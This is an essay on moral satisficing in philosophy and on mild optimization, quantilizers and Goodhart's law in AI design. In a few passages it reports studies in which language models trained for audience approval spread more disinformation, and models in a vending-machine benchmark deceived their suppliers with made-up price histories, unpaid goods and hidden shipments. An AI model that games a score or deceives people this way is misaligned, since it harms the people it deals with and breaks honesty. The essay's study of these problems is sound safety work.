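# Moral satisficing, mild optimization and quantilization: doing less than the best in ethics and in AI design

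## Background: maximizing and stopping short of the best

Moral satisficing is the philosophical view that an act can be permissible because its outcome is good enough, even when the agent could have brought about a better one. Mild optimization, a term from AI safety research, covers any AI design that achieves a goal adequately without pushing its objective to the extreme. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better options that a trusted source, such as a careful human, would produce. All three ideas depart from the model of an agent that always does the best it can.

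A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value by its own objective. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), where a is the option, o runs over its possible outcomes, P is probability and V is value. A fundraising appeal with an even chance of raising 10 or nothing has an expected value of 5, so a maximizer that values only funds would choose it over a certain 4 but not over a certain 6. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats most optimization as a variant of this pattern, a search through a space of options for one that scores highly.

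A maximizer need not be greedy or selfish, because it aims for the best outcome by its own objective. As Chappell points out in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, a maximizer that values equality will count an equal distribution as part of what makes an outcome good. Chappell also gives the usual reason for taking the maximizer as the default: once an agent has the right goals, it seems only rational to try to achieve them as well as possible. AI research has the same default. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, describes the expected utility maximizer as a common model of an idealized agent ("utility" here is just the number that scores an outcome).

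### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers rarely have a direct measure of what they want from an AI system. They might want a charity to flourish or a patient to recover, but they give the system something they can measure, such as funds raised or a test result. This stand-in is called a proxy objective, and it may leave out things the designers care about.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) formally sets out the gap between a proxy, M, and the real target, V. A correlation between M and V in some reference set of cases is limited evidence that they are associated there. It doesn't show that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V, because the correlation describes observed cases and choosing a policy for its M changes which cases come up.

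Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone selects for it strongly. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Marilyn Strathern later generalized the remark into its best-known form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. A test score indicates a capability only while the two move together, and developers weaken that link when they train on the test items or tune a model to please its raters.

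Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the coach will do better than by picking at random. But the tallest candidates rank highest partly for reasons unrelated to skill, so a coach who expects them to be as outstanding at basketball as they are tall will predictably be disappointed.

That disappointment, called regressional, is the mildest of four mechanisms that Demski and Garrabrant take from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal, just as carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. In the extremal kind, selection reaches options so unlike the usual ones that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the adversarial kind, another agent manipulates the proxy on purpose. As optimization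 gets stronger, these appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, so a designer who has dealt with the first may wrongly think the problem is solved. The extremal kind matters most here. It may not appear at all under weak optimization, and then it can appear suddenly.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process concentrates on options that score high and would rarely turn up otherwise. A coach who selects players by height applies little of it by turning away only the shortest few applicants. If the coach instead searches the whole world for the tallest person, the pressure is much greater, and the person chosen may well be unable to run.

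### Why anyone would want less than the best

In moral philosophy, maximizing consequentialism is a theory of duty that judges acts by the value of what they bring about. As Chappell defines it, an act is right when no alternative open to the agent would have produced more value, and wrong otherwise. Peter Singer drew the best-known conclusion in 1972, that we should give to people in need up to the point where a further gift would hurt us more than it helped them. Someone who lived by that rule would have little room for a life of her own, because the time and money spent on an evening with friends or a child's piano lessons would usually do more good elsewhere. Chappell also objects to the structure of the theory. We ordinarily think that morality rules out some options and leaves us free among the rest, and that a person can go beyond the call of duty. If duty already demands the best,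 we are free only to choose among equally good options, and nobody can do more than duty asks. The theory also oddly draws the line between right and wrong just below the very best act, so that losing a penny in Utopia would count as wrongdoing.

Maximizers have replies. Alastair Norcross distrusts the feeling that morality can't require so much, since the feeling suits the well-off people who shape the culture. Others point out that a more permissive morality also burdens the poor, who go without help. Defenders of the objection answer that a burden people must impose on themselves raises a separate question, whether they would deserve blame for refusing it. Chappell accepts that this makes sense of the objection but leaves open whether the intuitions behind it deserve trust when they excuse the affluent from helping. He suggests that critics rely on the structural complaint instead, which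 seems right to the extent that it doesn't depend on how much Singer's rule would burden anyone.

AI designers want systems that can stop short of the best option because the objective they give a system is probably wrong somewhere. MIRI gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Another example is a system that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. An omission in the objective does little damage while the system sticks to ordinary options, which seldom affect whatever the designers forgot. A hard search goes through options nobody would normally consider and keeps the one that scores highest, and that option may score highest because it sacrifices something the objective leaves out. So a flawed objective tends to do the most harm when a system pursues it hardest. But MIRI suggests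 that agents that look for good but not maximal strategies seem less likely to find extraordinary ones, which reduces the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks.

There is experimental evidence that optimizing a score can have this effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, twenty simulated people picked the one they preferred, and the model learned from the majority's choice. A second training method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then used another language model to look for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, none of which the training directly rewarded.

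Audience approval rose, and in eighteen of twenty comparisons so did the unwanted behavior, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training by the second method, Qwen won about 57.5% of contests against its untrained self, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The two exceptions were both Llama on social media. Its posts also became more popular, but disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% under one method and 5.53% under the other. This fits a caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stronger optimization need not turn a proxy harmful, since the result depends on the measure and the available choices. The simulated audiences are a real weakness, though in the one comparison that El and Zou repeated with human readers, the trained Llama's sales descriptions won 520 of 925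 times.

Much stronger systems also do things their score doesn't measure, but there is less evidence about the cause. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models, starting with $500 and told to make as much as they could, deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, an average of $14,428. Showing that the push for money caused the deceit would require comparing the same models under a modest target.

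### An AI that raises money for a charity

In this invented example, an AI raises money for a charity and can take five kinds of action. It sees a score for each one, the expected funds, but not the harm, such as cheated donors or lost trust. The table gives the harm in the same units as the funds. The second column shows how often a careful human fundraiser would take each kind of action.

| Action | How often a careful human takes it | Funds score (seen) | Harm (unseen) | Funds minus harm |
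|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly nothing | 30% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary appeal | 40% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Well-researched appeal | 20% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Pushy phone campaign | 9.9% | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Fabricated emergency | 0.1% | 12 | 1000 | −988 |

A maximizer fabricates the emergency because that option has the highest funds score, 12. The real result is 12 − 1000 = −988.

Now suppose the AI copies the human, taking each action as often as she would. Its expected funds are 0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.099 × 9 + 0.001 × 12 = 5.103. Its expected harm is 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 1000 = 1.099. The net result is 5.103 − 1.099 = 4.004.

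Copying is far better than maximizing in this case, though it isn't very good. The copy spends 30% of its time doing almost nothing, and its net result is about half of the 8 that either the well-researched appeal or the phone campaign would bring. It also isn't quite safe, since 1 of the 1.099 in expected harm comes from the action the human takes one time in a thousand.

The maximizer is working correctly. If its objective were the last column, it would choose one of the two actions worth 8 and do no great damage. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that Goodhart problems wouldn't arise for a system that directly optimized what we want. But to correct the objective, someone would first have to know about the harm, and experience may not reveal it. A person who watched the human fundraiser through a hundred campaigns would have about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of never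 seeing a fabricated emergency. Among the other four actions, more funds never means a worse net result, so the funds score would look like an excellent proxy to someone who had seen only those.

A little optimization pressure also helps. If the AI copies the human but never takes the laziest option, the remaining 70% of her behavior gives expected funds of about 6.43 and expected harm of 1.57. The net result of about 4.86 is better than plain copying, even though the chance of a fabricated emergency rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%. The maximizer raises that chance to 100%, a thousand times the human's rate, and the net result falls sharply.

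*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the same turn mathematically, by selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction of the options as ranked by the proxy. The outcome depends on tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, harder selection keeps improving the real result. As the errors' tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, harder selection first stops helping and then makes the real result worse. The charity case has only five rows, too few to have tails in the strict sense, but it resembles the cases where selection does harm. Funds range only from 2 to 12 while the unseen harm reaches 1000, so the AI can lose far more by choosing the top-ranked option than it can gain.

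Many possible agents fall between one that copies the human and one that maximizes the score. They differ in their reason for stopping short, which may be the agent's own life or the chance that its objective is wrong. They also differ in what counts as good enough, and the cutoff can be an amount of value or a place in a ranking. An agent also needs a way to search for options, a way to choose when several pass and, in designs like the quantilizer, a baseline of trusted behavior to draw options from. An AI that raises money will make many decisions, so a risk that looks small in one campaign may not stay small over a thousand.

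## Satisficing as a stopping rule and as a moral permission

The word "satisficing" covers two ways of ending up with less than the best. An agent may stop looking before it finds the best option, or it may find the best option and take a lesser one anyway. The economist Herbert Simon described the first in the 1950s, as an account of how people cope with limited knowledge. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote used the word for the second, claiming that it can be morally permissible.

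### Simon's stopping rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. To choose this way, a person would have to value every possible outcome, rank the values consistently and, if maximizing expected value, assign each outcome a probability. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and he wanted a model that a creature with ordinary knowledge and computing power could follow.

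He starts by simplifying the scores, so that the agent gives each satisfactory outcome a 1 and each unsatisfactory outcome a 0. The boundary between them is the agent's aspiration level. A man selling his house might set his level at $15,000, so that an offer of $16,000 is satisfactory and one of $14,000 is not.

The agent then looks for an option that can lead only to satisfactory outcomes. Once it finds one, more information couldn't improve its choice, because outcomes are graded only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In Simon's chess example, eight moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10^24 legal sequences. Simon looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position and dropped any that the opponent could spoil. In the two positions he tested, this required examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

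When options come one at a time, the agent takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. The result depends on the order in which options turn up. A house seller gets offers in a definite sequence, but nobody can predict the order in which a chess player will find moves. A quantilizer's result also depends on where its options come from.

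A fixed level could be so high that no option ever meets it, or so low that nearly every option does, so Simon lets it change with experience. It rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has trouble finding any. A seller who gets three good offers in a week will hope for more, and one who hears nothing for two months will settle for less. The agent can also keep its level and widen the search, as the seller would by advertising in another town. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening the search.

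The rule also works for goods that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a mild winter is worth. The fundraising AI from the earlier example could have one minimum for funds and another for donors' trust, if its designers thought to include trust.

In a 1956 paper on the environments in which organisms choose, Simon introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". He argued that living things generally do well enough to meet their needs without doing as well as possible.

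If the seller knows the odds of future offers, satisficing is just maximizing with the cost of searching included, as the appendix to Simon's 1955 paper shows. The seller should set each day's acceptance price at the amount he can expect to get by not selling that day and choosing well afterwards, which he finds by working backward. Suppose he must sell within three days, and each day brings one offer that is equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $20,000. On the third day he must take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything less. He then has a 50% chance of an offer of $16,000 or $20,000 and otherwise expects $15,000 the next day, which averages $16,500. So on the first day he should hold out for more than $16,500, and refuse an offer of $16,000 that he would accept on the second day.

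This seller maximizes his expected price by stopping at a good enough offer. But to do this he needs nearly complete information about future offers, and Simon argues that real sellers don't have it. They start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust, without calculating probabilities. Simon adds that an agent who knew the cost of finding more options could work out how long to keep searching, but that agents generally don't know it.

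Later work in this line returns to maximizing as a way to compare methods of choosing. In *Resource Rationality* (2023), Icard treats thinking as something that uses time and energy, so being rational partly means knowing when to skip the more demanding kinds. He judges a method to be the best available to an agent only relative to what counts as things going well for that agent and the limits on what it can do.

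None of this implies that an agent may turn down a better option it already has. Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are very satisfactory. He mainly answers that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before the next arrives, and so may not face both at once. He also suggests that grading offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory can roughly stand in for a finer scale on which each extra dollar matters less. When several offers above the acceptance price arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest.

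### Slote's permission and Pettit's reply

In their symposium *Satisficing consequentialism*, Pettit and Slote (1984) debated whether a morality that judges by consequences can accept less than the best. Slote defended moral satisficing even for an agent who knowingly passes up a better act, which Simon's seller never does.

Slote argues partly from choices about one's own good. Suppose you feel fine after a good lunch. There is a snack within reach that you would enjoy, but you leave it because you don't need it. That seems sane, and it doesn't look like a miscalculation. If a reasonable person can pass up a little extra good for herself, perhaps a person can also act rightly while producing less good than she could.

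How far the example generalizes depends on the kind of value involved. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds satisficing very attractive when the level that counts as good enough is an absolute amount and the values are subjective ones like happiness. But he warns that a principle can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another. Nietzsche thought that society should be organized to maximize the excellence of its few most excellent members. Someone who values excellence can at least understand this view, but nobody is drawn to the idea of maximizing the happiness of society's happiest members. By the same reasoning, a case about snacks is weak evidence about whether a scientist may knowingly settle for the less important discovery.

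In reply, the philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that someone who judges by consequences can have good, though inconclusive, reasons to prefer a policy of satisficing to one of maximizing. But he argues that without such a reason, satisficing is irrational for anyone, whether or not they judge by consequences.

The second part is easiest to see with numbers. In the charity example, suppose that an ordinary appeal has a net result of 5, a well-researched appeal has a net result of 8, and the fundraiser knows both figures. Suppose also that 5 is good enough. If she picks the ordinary appeal because the other would take up her weekend, she has a reason. But if both are equally easy and she says only that 5 is enough, she hasn't given a reason to choose the ordinary appeal over the other, because 8 is enough too.

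Slote could reply that needing nothing more is itself a reason. This has some force in the snack case, but other reasons may be involved, such as the bother of eating or a full person's not much wanting the snack. If she doesn't want it, the snack may not be better for her at all. Pettit seems right to me that the fundraiser owes us something more. Moral satisficing also faces the objection that it permits pointless losses to other people.

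Philosophers now often distinguish two positions that Slote's examples can suggest. On the modest one, a person may take the lesser option because it serves something else she cares about, which some call "motivated submaximization". On the radical one, she may take it simply because it is good enough. Pettit's reply is aimed at the radical view. In some unusual cases, there is no best option to choose. If you could choose any degree of well-being, however high, you could always have chosen more. Some philosophers conclude that every choice would be irrational, but many think that you could reasonably settle on some very high degree. A defender of Pettit can agree with them, since the lack of a best option is a reason to stop somewhere.

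### Four fundraisers

The two kinds of satisficing can lead to different choices in the same situation. Suppose four people each have to choose a fundraising letter for a charity, and an agency sends each of them three drafts a day for three days. Counting both the money raised and any harm done, Monday's drafts are worth 2, 4 and 3, Tuesday's are worth 6, 8 and 3, and Wednesday's are worth 10, 7 and 5. A letter worth at least 5 is good enough.

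Ruth and Lena stop as soon as a day's batch includes a good enough draft, so they stop on Tuesday. Karl and Omar read all nine drafts. Ruth and Karl think they must use the best draft they have seen, while Lena and Omar think they may use any good enough draft they have seen. The table gives the worth of the letters each person could send.

| | Stops at the first good enough batch | Reads every draft |
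|---|---|---|
| Must use the best draft seen | Ruth: 8 | Karl: 10 |
| May use any good enough draft seen | Lena: 6 or 8 | Omar: 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 |

Ruth is like Simon's seller, who takes the highest of the day's offers. She misses the letter worth 10 only because she never sees it. Omar has the permission that Slote defends, and he could knowingly send a letter worth half as much as the best. Lena stops early and also has the permission, while Karl is the maximizer.

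Suppose a colleague offers the letter worth 10 for free on Tuesday evening. Ruth has to use it, but Lena is still permitted to send the one worth 6. So Pettit's demand for a reason applies to Lena and Omar. Ruth can already explain why she settled for 8, since another day of reading would have taken more time and she didn't know what she would find on Wednesday.

If the drafts came one at a time and the standard stayed at 5, Ruth and Lena would always do the same thing. The first good enough draft would also be the best they had seen, because every earlier one had fallen short. The permission to take a lesser option makes no difference until the agent knows of at least two options that pass, which may be one reason people confuse it with the stopping rule. The permission also doesn't determine what the agent will do. Omar is free to send the letter worth 10 every time, and then nobody could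 tell him from Karl by their letters.

### Criterion and procedure

Philosophers draw a more general distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The two can differ. An emergency doctor may choose a treatment by following a checklist, although what makes the treatment right is that it helps the patient.

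Pettit and Brennan (1986), in *Restrictive consequentialism*, argue that even if we should evaluate options by how much probable value they produce, it need not be sensible to select them on that basis. It may often be more rational to limit or give up such calculations and choose in some other way.

Simon's rule is a decision procedure, while Slote's proposal is about what makes an act right, so someone can accept either without the other. Ruth might believe that the right letter is always the best one and still stop early, because reading every draft would do less good overall. Omar might believe that any letter worth 5 is right and still aim for the best, perhaps out of habit.

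By a maximizing criterion, Ruth was wrong to send the letter worth 8 if we judge her by the drafts that existed, but stopping may have been best if we judge her by what she could expect. Suppose that a day's delay loses the charity 1, and she thinks there is a one in four chance that Wednesday brings a letter worth 10 and otherwise nothing better than 8. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and a loss of 1, so a maximizer with her information would stop too. In this case she makes the best choice given what she knows, even though she doesn't send the best letter.

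### A satisficing machine

An early proposal in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgment into artificial agents, conflates these ideas. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) defends "satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism" as a moral theory for machines. The theory is hedonistic because it counts happiness as the only good, and act utilitarian because it judges each act by its effects on everyone's happiness. The paper argues that humans have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have this duty too because they have the same duties as humans.

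Lucas and Comstock were responding to Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built a prototype of EthEl, a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take her medicine. The Andersons based EthEl on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. As Lucas and Comstock describe it, EthEl scores each action from −2 to 2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Suppose the patient is an hour late with a pill and can safely wait longer. A reminder scores 0, 0 and −1, and silence scores 0, 0 and 2, so EthEl stays silent. As the danger grows, the reminder's first two scores rise to 2, bringing its total to 3, and EthEl reminds her. If she keeps refusing, EthEl has to decide whether to notify a nurse or relative.

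Lucas and Comstock think that machines will eventually do better without Ross's duties. They imagine a successor called HedonMed, which would consider every relevant feature of the situation, find all the satisficing actions, and take any one of them. It would override the patient's autonomy on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. An act meets the minimal standard if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy.

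So far HedonMed is in Omar's position, with full knowledge and permission to take any option that passes. But Lucas and Comstock also say that satisficing choices take into account the time and effort of gathering information and calculating, which was Simon's concern. When HedonMed can't finish its calculations in time, it uses rules of thumb. Lucas and Comstock take this idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people in ordinary life should mostly follow familiar moral rules because they lack the time and information to work out the consequences. HedonMed keeps calculating in the meantime, and its final answer replaces the rule. It acts before finishing its calculations only when it has to, whereas Simon saw stopping early as the normal way to choose.

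The chapter also contains a maximizing criterion. Lucas and Comstock assume at the outset that agents ought always to prefer the choices they can reasonably expect to have the best overall consequences, and they conclude that their machines "will have only the duty to produce the greatest good". That is Karl's position. Suppose another reminder would do the patient some good, calling a nurse would do her more, and neither would make anyone unhappy. The minimal standard permits HedonMed to do either, but the duty to produce the greatest good requires it to call the nurse.

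The minimal standard is also unclear about the baseline for judging whether someone loses happiness. Lucas and Comstock say that a doctor who follows their theory would withhold a drug from Paul, who has a small and tolerable pain, if Peter would die without it. Paul would then be no worse off than he was before, but worse off than he would have been with the drug.

The distinction between criterion and procedure justifies satisficing better for Ruth than for HedonMed. On this view, the right act would be the best one, and satisficing would be a practical way of getting close to it. Ruth saves herself a day of reading, but HedonMed finds all the satisficing acts before it picks one. HedonMed could still save some effort, since checking that an option passes can be easier than finding the best, as Simon points out about production plans. But Lucas and Comstock praise machines for taking no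 shortcuts and for continuing until they have considered every relevant factor. Once HedonMed has done all that, it could choose the best act with little extra effort. If it picks a lesser one at random, it needs the further reason that Pettit asks for.

Doubt about HedonMed's scores could be a reason for it to choose less than the highest-scoring option, as doubt about the objective is for AI designers. Lucas and Comstock concede that programmers have to start by turning expert intuitions into numbers, and that how they set those first values is critical and controversial. But their argument for satisficing doesn't use this doubt, and HedonMed as they describe it relies on its calculations even when they contradict a familiar moral duty.

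## Two reasons for not maximizing: the agent's own interests and the agent's possible error

Pettit asked anyone who knowingly takes the lesser option to give a reason. A fundraiser might say that writing the better letter would use up her weekend. The designers of a fundraising AI might say that they don't trust the score used to rank the letters. Both answers describe motivated submaximization, in which the agent has a further reason for taking less. They are easy to confuse because they often recommend the same modest behavior, but the fundraiser's reason protects her own interests, while the designers' reason protects everyone the AI might harm.

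### A permission with a price

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) took seriously the complaint that a maximizing morality leaves people little room for lives of their own and so damages their integrity, the fit between their values and what they do. In response, he proposed an agent-centred prerogative, a moral permission to give one's own interests extra weight and so to do less than the best overall.

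Scheffler rejected a crude version of this permission, in which a person must do the best half the time and may do anything she likes the other half. She would alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and with no moral limits on her free half, she could use it to be cruel. Scheffler wanted a permission that applies throughout a person's life, except when other people would lose too much.

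A later essay, which the revised edition of the book includes, has a rough formula for this. Let P be the act the agent prefers, and let A be any act with a better overall outcome. She may do P as long as, for every such A,

L ≤ M × C

Here L is the total net loss to other people if she does P instead of A, C is her own net loss if she does A instead of P, and M is the extra weight she may give herself. If M is 1, she may never choose an act with a worse overall outcome, because the better act always gives others more than it takes from her. The 1982 text compares her sacrifice with the whole drop in value, L − C, instead of with the others' loss alone. This only lowers the multiplier by one, so a weight of 5 in the later version equals a weight of 4 in the earlier one.

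Suppose Nadia raises money for a charity and has three options. The good she does for others and what she gives up are measured on the same scale, and M is 5.

| Option | Good for others | Cost to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary appeal | 5 | 0.5 |
| Well-researched appeal | 8 | 1.5 |

If Nadia sends the ordinary appeal instead of the well-researched one, others lose 3 and she saves 1. Since 3 is less than 5 × 1, she may send it. Doing nearly nothing also passes the test when compared with the well-researched appeal, because 6 is less than 5 × 1.5. But it fails when compared with the ordinary appeal, because others would lose 3 and she would save only 0.5, and 3 is more than 5 × 0.5. So the large sacrifice required by the best act doesn't excuse Nadia from making an improvement that requires only a small one. She may always send the well-researched appeal, which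 goes beyond what duty requires.

Scheffler didn't say how large M should be, and he called the appearance of mathematical precision artificial. He also left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised the more serious difficulty that the formula counts the size of other people's losses but not who causes them. Most of us think that a person needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough to let her keep the money. Kagan argued that the same M would let her kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler thought the comparison misleading because refraining from harm usually requires much less sacrifice than preventing it. Feeding starving people in distant countries takes money and closes off other plans, whereas not mailing them poisoned food takes almost nothing. He also explored a ban on harming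 others in pursuit of one's own less than optimal ends. Some such ban seems necessary, since sparing the uncle and saving the stranger would each leave her $10,000 worse off.

### Preventing good for nothing

Unlike Nadia's permission, Slote's doesn't depend on what the agent would have to give up to do the better act. In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that satisficing therefore permits far too much. On the simplest theory of this kind, an act is right if its outcome is worth at least some fixed amount, say 5. A charity appeal is about to raise 10, but a passerby tears down some of its posters for no reason and it raises only 6. By this standard he has acted rightly, although leaving the posters alone would have been both better and easier. Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness and argued that other versions of satisficing also permit it, including those that require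 only an outcome close to the best.

Tim Mulgan had already made a similar point with a runaway trolley carrying ten passengers toward a cliff. Someone on a bridge can stop it either by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track or by shooting an innocent bystander, Bob, so that his body falls in front of it. Shooting Bob achieves about 90% of the possible good, so a satisficer who asks for 90% has to permit it. A higher standard would forbid the shooting, but Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that a standard strict enough to avoid such cases would no longer serve the purpose of satisficing, which was to make morality much less demanding. Turri denied in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily* that Mulgan's case refutes satisficing, but agreed that it challenges satisficers to spell out a key part of their theory.

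One form of satisficing lets an agent do less than the best only when the best would require some sacrifice from her. Bradley conceded that a version of this view doesn't permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness, but he rejected it because it permits people to prevent better outcomes for reasons that seem too weak. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, calls this the inappropriate, as opposed to gratuitous, prevention of goodness, and tries to exclude both.

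Rogers holds that a person must bring about an appreciably better situation unless doing so would take a significant sacrifice. The person on Mulgan's bridge must therefore push the sandbag. But Trent, who is relaxing on a bench, needn't walk to a snack stand for a candy bar he would enjoy, since the gain is tiny and getting it would take some trouble. Rogers admits that judgments about which sacrifices are significant will be largely intuitive, and offers no precise method for making them. This is a weakness, though Scheffler's M has the same one.

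In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell makes a bigger change, arguing that no amount of value counts as good enough by itself. An agent does enough if she does the best she can without taking on more of a burden than morality can reasonably ask of her. If she chooses to take on more, she must do the best she can at that level too. The passerby fails this test because leaving the posters alone would have been no harder for him than tearing them down.

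Rogers and Chappell both answer Bradley by making the permission to do less depend on how much doing more would burden the agent. Their answer brings satisficing close to Scheffler's prerogative, and Chappell notes that his view could go by that name. It also gives up the radical idea that someone may take a lesser option simply because it is good enough.

### Limits on willpower

Chappell thinks the demand that matters is the effort of will an act takes, rather than the money or well-being the agent loses. Suppose you could give a large part of your savings to effective charities but have never seriously considered it. Now suppose you set up the same transfer while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and only have to refrain from canceling it. You would lose the same amount of money in both cases, but Chappell thinks the second asks less of you. An act can also take effort without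 making the agent worse off. Someone may know that exercise will make him feel better, even while he is doing it, and still struggle to get himself to the gym.

In Chappell's theory, an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that takes no more willpower than a ceiling, X, or than the act itself, whichever is greater. X is the effort a person must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others and so avoid deserving blame. The ceiling is therefore higher for selfish people, who would otherwise be required to do less good because kindness is harder for them. If a selfish man becomes more caring and needs only a quarter of the effort to behave decently, his ceiling also falls to a quarter.

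Slater's objection concerns acts that take more effort than the ceiling, X. Suppose X is zero because any help would take a terrible sacrifice. One act takes 5 units of effort and does 10 units of good. Another takes slightly more effort and does 10,000. The theory permits doing nothing, but it also permits the act that does only 10, because no act that takes 5 units of effort or less does more good.

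Slater adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems that you needn't help, but that if you do, you must save both. Chappell's theory agrees as long as the two rescues are equally hard. Slater then supposes that the second child has a cold that you know you would catch, which makes saving both very slightly harder. The theory now permits you to save one child and leave the other to die, and in a similar case with Bob and the sandbag, it permits murder.

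A defender of satisficing could require people to choose the best of the acts that take roughly the same effort. Slater replies with a donor who finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard but £100 noticeably harder. Suppose £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and each pound in between does a little extra good. If she compares only the gifts within her first range, she must give £99 but needn't add the pound that would save the second child. If she has to compare again from each new amount, she may have to keep giving until she meets the extreme demands that satisficers wanted to avoid.

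Slater finds it more promising to divide the extra good by the extra effort and require the better act whenever the result is high enough. But he thinks this fails too, because of people with unusual motives. Imagine a woman who can reach either the sandbag or the gun, though she will lose her legs on the way to either. She hates Bob so much that she would need enormous willpower to go to the sandbag. The extra effort is so large that the test permits her to shoot him. Chappell's general answer to malicious agents is that their ceiling rises as far as they need to overcome the malice. That doesn't seem to help here, because a ceiling high enough to forbid the shooting would also require her to fetch the sandbag, so she would no longer be permitted to stay where she is and keep her legs.

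Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that the problem is the ceiling on burdens itself, because a low burden can be too much to ask and a very high one can be obligatory. If a billing error leaves you with a spare bouquet, you may stay in your chair instead of walking through bad weather to give it to a neighbor who would enjoy it a little. But if you are stuck on a railway track and could survive only by blowing up a full train, you must not do it. Weber therefore drops the ceiling and keeps a ratio of added good to added burden. An act is permissible if no alternative does more good for the same burden or less, and no more burdensome alternative adds enough good for each unit of added burden.

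This gives the right answer about the child with the cold, because saving a whole life does a great deal of good and a cold is a small burden. As Weber says, the rule has the same structure as Scheffler's prerogative, so the argument about effort leads back to something close to Scheffler's 1982 proposal. However, Scheffler gives independent importance to the agent's own point of view, while Weber relies on intuitions about when blame is appropriate and leaves room for the view that we always have most reason to do the best. The woman who hates Bob is still a problem for the rule if effort counts as a burden, because the ratio includes her reluctance whatever its source.

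Slater (2019), in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, objects that Chappell's view requires people who go beyond their duty to do so efficiently. On that view, a man who takes his mother to his favorite restaurant, when he had no duty to take her out, acts wrongly if she would have enjoyed her own favorite enough to make the evening slightly better overall. Weber's rule can avoid this verdict if going to her restaurant would be a little harder for him, because the small gain may not justify the added burden.

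### An agent with nothing to protect

All these theories need a figure for how much the agent would lose by doing the better act. If an AI has no interests of its own, C is 0 for everything it might do, and M × C is 0 however large M is. The prerogative then permits no act that leaves others worse off than a better alternative would, so the AI must maximize. Computing time and electricity don't change this, because their cost falls on the owner and so counts among the gains and losses of other people.

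Chappell's theory leads to the same conclusion. He imagines Adam, who must choose between saving his best friend and saving five strangers after taking a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and attachments. In this "coldly robotic state", Adam can easily choose the strangers, although he knows he will be devastated for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. Chappell is inclined to accept that Adam must save the five, if that really is the morally best act. An AI that needs no willpower to act would always be in Adam's position, except that it would not grieve afterwards.

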